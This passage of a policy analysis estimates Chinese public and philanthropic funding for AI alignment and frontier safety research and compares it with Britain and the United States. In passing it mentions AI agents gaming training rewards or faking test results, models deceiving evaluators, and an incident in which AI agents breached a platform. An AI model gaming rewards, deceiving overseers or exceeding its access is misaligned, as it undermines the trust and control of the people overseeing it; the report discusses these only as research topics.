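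The megaproject accounts for 96 percent of this pool, and its published rounds all predate ChatGPT. Without it, the shares rise to about 3 percent under the narrow rule and 14 percent under the broad one. But the remaining calls are small and unusually close to language models. Chinese "AI research" funding is more likely to go to robots or smart factories, where alignment seldom comes up. A range of 0.1 to 1 percent for the narrow rule and 2 to 10 percent for the broad one seems reasonable, though other limits are also defensible.

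| Rule | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.1 percent of 17 billion = 17 million yuan | 1 percent of 58 billion = 580 million yuan |
| Broad | 2 percent of 17 billion = 340 million yuan | 10 percent of 58 billion = 5.8 billion yuan |

In dollars, the narrow range is about $2.5 million to $85 million and the broad range is about $50 million to $850 million. The narrow bottom-up estimate falls within the narrow top-down one. This is mildly reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements, because both estimates rely on guesses based on the same limited knowledge of the field.

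The broad estimates overlap only between 340 million and 1.55 billion yuan. The top figure of 5.8 billion yuan looks too high. It equals about 14 percent of NSFC's 2026 grant budget, and the state could spend that much only if ministries and provinces were charging a lot of AI security products to their research budgets. That is possible, since development is by far the larger part of the base, but there is no good evidence for it.

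The total depends most on the counting rule. In the top-down estimate, switching from the narrow rule to the broad one multiplies the low result by 20 and the high result by 10. The safety share has the next largest effect, with a tenfold range under the narrow rule. In the bottom-up estimate, the most important unknown is how many people at state laboratories work on alignment and severe risks. Changing only that number from 50 to 300 raises the low narrow total from 50 million to 200 million yuan.

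### Comparison with Britain and the United States

Britain is easier to compare because its AI Security Institute has a known starting budget of £50 million a year, or about 460 million yuan. This is close to the top of the narrow estimate from below for all of China, so this one institute may well receive more public money than all state-funded alignment and frontier safety research at Chinese civilian institutions.

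The definitions behind the two figures only partly match. The British figure covers one institute and leaves out university grants, so it understates Britain's total. That money also pays British salaries. The staffing assumptions above imply 150 to 600 people in China, compared with the more than 100 full-time staff reported for the British institute. China could therefore have more people working on the subject for less money.

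Even a rough US equivalent is hard to estimate. The federal budget figures that Colvin and colleagues used divide computing research into 11 categories, with one for AI and another for cybersecurity and privacy, but none for AI safety. US agencies planned $654.4 million for the AI category in the 2020 fiscal year, plus $319.1 million for AI work in other categories. Calculating how much of this was for safety would require reading through individual projects, as it would for China.

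Even for AI as a whole, the comparison with US spending depends on which estimate of Chinese spending is chosen. Colvin and colleagues' estimate of $138 million for 2018 is about a fifth of the American AI category. The top of Acharya and Arnold's range for civilian spending is almost six times the American total of $974 million. They concluded that the two governments' spending was of the same order of magnitude, and that China probably wasn't dramatically outspending the United States.

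Paper counts can't show how much China spends either. According to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap*, a newsletter summary of Stanford's AI Index, China produced 812 papers on responsible AI in 2025 and the United States produced 394. But "responsible AI" covers more than alignment, and a paper can take one student a summer or a large team several years.

### Which disclosures would help?

The most useful number would be the total headcount of the safety teams at Shanghai AI Laboratory and the other state laboratories. If it were 150, the narrow bottom-up estimate would shrink from 50–480 million yuan to 110–300 million. The laboratories could publish this number without revealing anything about their models. A figure for the computing time that safety teams use would narrow the estimate further, because computing accounts for much of the uncertainty about cost per person.

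CAICT and the other testing institutes matter more for the broad count. They would need to report research separately from routine compliance tests and disclose how much companies pay.

The narrow figure of zero was right for the AI megaproject's rounds up to 2022, but it could now be badly out of date. It would be easier to update if the program published topics and award sizes again. The restricted June 2026 guide would show whether the program still has no task on alignment, but not how much the winners received.

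NSFC's spending could be estimated better without new disclosures. Acharya and Arnold found their 1,268 AI grants by searching titles and abstracts in Dimensions, a subscription database. A researcher with access could search similarly for alignment, jailbreaks, deception and interpretability, then read the abstracts to remove false matches. The resulting count would replace the guess of 0.25 to 1 percent.

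## What goes unfunded when the state is the main payer?

In China, safety research outside state institutions and AI companies has very few sources of funding. Chinese donors give billions of yuan a year to science, but there is no known figure for how much goes to AI safety. Foreign foundations have to give through channels that favor established institutions, and companies mostly pay for what regulators or customers demand. People who want to work on safety full-time and independently are the most likely to go unfunded.

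Nick Corvino, a former ChinaTalk analyst who now studies China and AI at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote in a ChinaTalk essay on 5 October 2026 that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money," according to EconoTimes. He blamed limited philanthropy and a lack of established full-time jobs. Ten days later, Concordia AI covered AI safety funding in its newsletter.

As EconoTimes points out, the available figures don't show how much independent groups receive, so nobody can test Corvino's phrase directly. It can't be literally true of every group, because Concordia AI, which Ng describes as a Beijing-based social enterprise, has enough money to run a platform that monitors frontier AI risks, and launched a second version of it in July 2026. But Concordia AI is already established, so its funding doesn't show that a new group could find any.

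### Chinese donors

Chinese social organizations and Red Cross bodies received an estimated 151 billion yuan in donations in 2023, according to Tsinghua University's Institute for Philanthropy and Yishan Data, as cited by EconoTimes. Companies gave 76.58 percent of this and individuals 22.42 percent. Scientific research received 14.6 billion yuan, or 9.65 percent.

Chinese donors give about 14.6 billion yuan a year to science, about a third of what the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) budgeted for grants in 2026. If 0.1 percent of that went to AI safety, the field would receive 14.6 million yuan a year, more than three times the estimated annual amount for safety topics in NSFC's larger AI call. The lack of donors who choose AI safety is therefore a bigger problem than the size of Chinese science philanthropy.

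Corporate donors dominate giving, which makes it harder for research groups to be independent. Some of the companies with the most money and interest in AI also build the models that an independent group would want to test. Corporate donations can also go to people who already have jobs. In 2022, for example, Tencent pledged 10 billion yuan over ten years to a basic science program that supports established scientists at universities and institutes.

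The sector is also young. Corvino dates its modern growth to after the 2008 Sichuan earthquake and treats the 2016 Charity Law as a milestone. The law counts promoting science as a charitable purpose, so AI safety research can qualify. But only charities with a special qualification may raise money from the public, and other groups have to work through one of them.

A 2023 amendment to China's Charity Law added a provision that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party. This doesn't prohibit research on deceptive models or biological weapons, which officials list as risks, but it is more of a problem for a group that wants to publish criticism of police surveillance or of how regulators define safety. A cautious donor may avoid such a group even if no official has objected to its work.

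### How foreign money can enter

American safety research shows what funders other than the state can pay for. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. The grant is worth about 245 million yuan, around half the top estimate of China's annual civilian state spending on alignment and frontier safety, but it may cover several years.

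This money has some ties to the AI industry, since Stan also reports that the next wave of it depends on AI companies going public. Even so, Redwood could investigate a leading developer without approval from a ministry or university.

A foreign foundation could not easily set up something similar in China. The Overseas NGO Law, in force since 2017, gives it two ways to operate:

- **A representative office.** The foundation needs a Chinese government body or an authorized organization as its sponsor, and must then register with the police.
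- **A temporary activity.** The foundation needs a Chinese partner, which files the project with the police. The project can last up to a year, and the money must go through the partner's bank account with separate accounts.

A foundation that does neither may not work in mainland China or pay others to do so on its behalf. The law also bars people and organizations in China from accepting the money.

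If three graduates in Beijing wanted to spend two years studying how AI agents hide their mistakes, and an American foundation offered to pay them, they couldn't act as the Chinese partner themselves. The partner must be a state body, a public institution, or an officially recognized social organization, so a company wouldn't qualify either. The graduates would probably have to persuade a university to take the money and to file the project again for the second year, which would effectively make it a university project.

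Universities have an easier route because the law exempts exchanges and cooperation between foreign and Chinese schools, scientific institutes and academic organizations. A professor in Britain can therefore work with one at Tsinghua under other state rules, without registering as an NGO. The exemption doesn't cover private foundations, so it helps people who already belong to an institution.

The law also bans foreign nonprofits from funding political activities but doesn't define them precisely. A new jailbreak test is unlikely to count as political, but a study of how the Party supervises AI companies might. Even so, Coefficient Giving was hiring grantmakers with a China background in May 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*. It may not fund research inside the country, since a funder can support a lot of work on China from Washington or London.

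### Why companies don't fill the gap

Chinese AI companies have engineers, computing power and access to their own models, so in principle they could fund much of the research that the state does not fund. They pay for work that regulators require, such as writing the thousands of test questions needed to launch a chatbot. Research on loss of control is harder to justify as an expense, because no regulator requires it for approval and few customers ask for it.

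Only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with any release over the past year, according to Concordia AI figures cited in an opinion column in Jewish World Review. Outsiders can't tell whether the other five tested their models for safety.

A department's name is a poor guide to safety spending. ByteDance has put a new AI data and safety department at the same level as Douyin, its Chinese video app, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026). The department reportedly finds, generates, cleans and evaluates training data, and its head previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. Clean data can make a model safer, but ByteDance needs it to build a good model anyway, so counting the department's whole budget as safety spending would greatly overstate what the company spends on safety.

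Executives' expectations may also affect what companies fund. In *Trump on superintelligence*, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) writes that Chinese AI companies seem to take human-level AI seriously, but not yet AI far beyond human ability. A company with that view has less reason to pay for research on controlling much more capable systems, though it may still build them. Zhipu, for example, wants its next model to be "fully self-training."

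These companies do more than the law requires. In September and October 2026, Concordia AI covered a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, limits on the use of Kimi for cyberattacks, and DeepSeek's efforts to stop agents from gaming their training rewards. DeepSeek's work is close to alignment research. It also improves the product, since a coding agent that fakes its test results is useless to a paying customer.

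Companies have a business reason to fix problems that annoy customers or help criminals. Concordia's monitoring results for early 2026 are consistent with this, with safeguards against misuse improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. But the monitoring also covers foreign developers, so the weakness isn't peculiar to China.

Independent companies can sell safety services, but Corvino notes that they depend on customers willing to pay. A startup that can sell banks a content filter would struggle to sell them a two-year study of whether future models might deceive their evaluators.

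### Topics and careers that lose out

The clearest gap is in funding for independent investigations. When an AI agent causes harm in China, a state institute or the developer can investigate, but an independent group would have trouble paying its staff. Neither the state nor the company has much reason to fund a public report that embarrasses it. The problem is worse for research on the safety of police or military AI.

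Slow, uncertain alignment research is also underfunded, though less so. A professor can pursue it with a general grant, but few funders would support a team of engineers for five years to test an unusual theory. Interdisciplinary work may also miss out, since a group that combined machine learning, law and the study of accidents might not suit the reviewers in any one field.

Young researchers in China usually choose between a university, a state laboratory and a company. NSFC has barred postdocs and graduate students from leading projects in its AI calls, so those with a good idea need a professor to support it. Their counterparts in the United States or Britain can sometimes get a fellowship or small grant to work on an idea alone for a year.

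*dorms for ai safety*, a post by someone who lives between London and Beijing, describes a related shortage. It praises the influence of hubs such as London and San Francisco and argues that China lacks a central one, despite newer organizations such as Concordia AI and Beijing's AI safety institute. This is one person's impression, and the situation may be changing. The host of *Nathan Goes to China*, from the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, attended the launch of an AI safety hub in Beijing in July 2026. If the hub offers paid positions to people without a university post, it would meet part of the need.

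### Do university grants make up for it?

China arguably doesn't need many independent researchers because its universities already do safety research. They host most of the leading safety groups, and their output has grown quickly. General grants also let professors move into safety research without asking permission for each paper.

This is good evidence that researchers in China study alignment, but weaker evidence that careers and investigations get funded. Universities reward publications, so a professor has little reason to spend six months reproducing a company's safety tests or maintaining a tool for others. A general grant also wouldn't pay for one experienced engineer.

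State funding can also grow quickly. NSFC's budget for its special AI calls rose more than tenfold in a year. Climate policy is a larger precedent. In *How China became climate-pilled*, Chan (2026) argues that Chinese policymakers came to see climate change as a real danger to address at home in the late 2000s. He says energy security alone wouldn't explain why China is trying to move away from coal, which it has in abundance, or to cut emissions from steel and cement.

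Chan thinks AI safety could follow the same path if officials see it as a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand. One sign of movement is a November 2026 essay in the Party journal *Qiushi*, which warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. As jacquesthibs notes, some readers may take that as the journal's own view, and the essay doesn't call for slowing down.

The climate comparison has limits. Solar panels and electric cars became large industries, so local governments could support climate policy and economic growth together, but alignment research has no comparable product. A sudden increase in state money would go mostly to existing institutions, and some would probably go to content control. The increase could make Chinese safety research much larger without creating any organization able to criticize the state or a major company.

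### A minimum share for safety

Several prominent Chinese experts have proposed a simple remedy, which is to reserve a fixed share of AI research money for safety.

| Proposal | Chinese backers include | Share | Who should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a paper from autumn 2023 | Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin, Xue Lan | At least one third | Large technology companies and public funders |
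| Statement from a dialogue of scientists near Oxford, October 2023 | Yao, Zhang | One third | Leading developers, with governments funding academic and nonprofit research in at least the same proportion |
| Statement from the same series' meeting in Beijing, March 2024 | Yao, Zhang, Xue, Fu Ying | At least one third | AI developers and government funders |
| Zhang's own talks | Zhang | 10 percent | Organizations developing frontier models |

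The Oxford statement is the most relevant to independent researchers because it mentions nonprofits. A share paid only by companies, or only to universities, might not improve independent researchers' funding.

No known official Chinese document has adopted either number, although the idea is not obscure and Xue and Fu are well connected in government. Neither the 2026–2030 plan nor the companies' safety commitments of December 2024 set a percentage. A future AI law could set one, but the current drafts by legal experts are not government policy.

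If safety is defined narrowly, the proposals would require an enormous increase in spending. If China's public spending on civilian AI research is 17 billion to 58 billion yuan a year, 10 percent would be 1.7 billion to 5.8 billion, and a third would be 5.7 billion to 19 billion. Even the smallest of these sums is more than three times the top estimate for current spending on alignment and frontier safety. At 400,000 yuan per person, 1.7 billion yuan would pay for more than 4,000 researchers a year, far more than the field could soon hire. A share that rose over several years would be more practical.

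The same 10 percent target might require very little of ministries under a broad definition, since by the most generous estimate they would already have reached it. A minimum share would therefore help alignment researchers only if the rule also specified which research counts.
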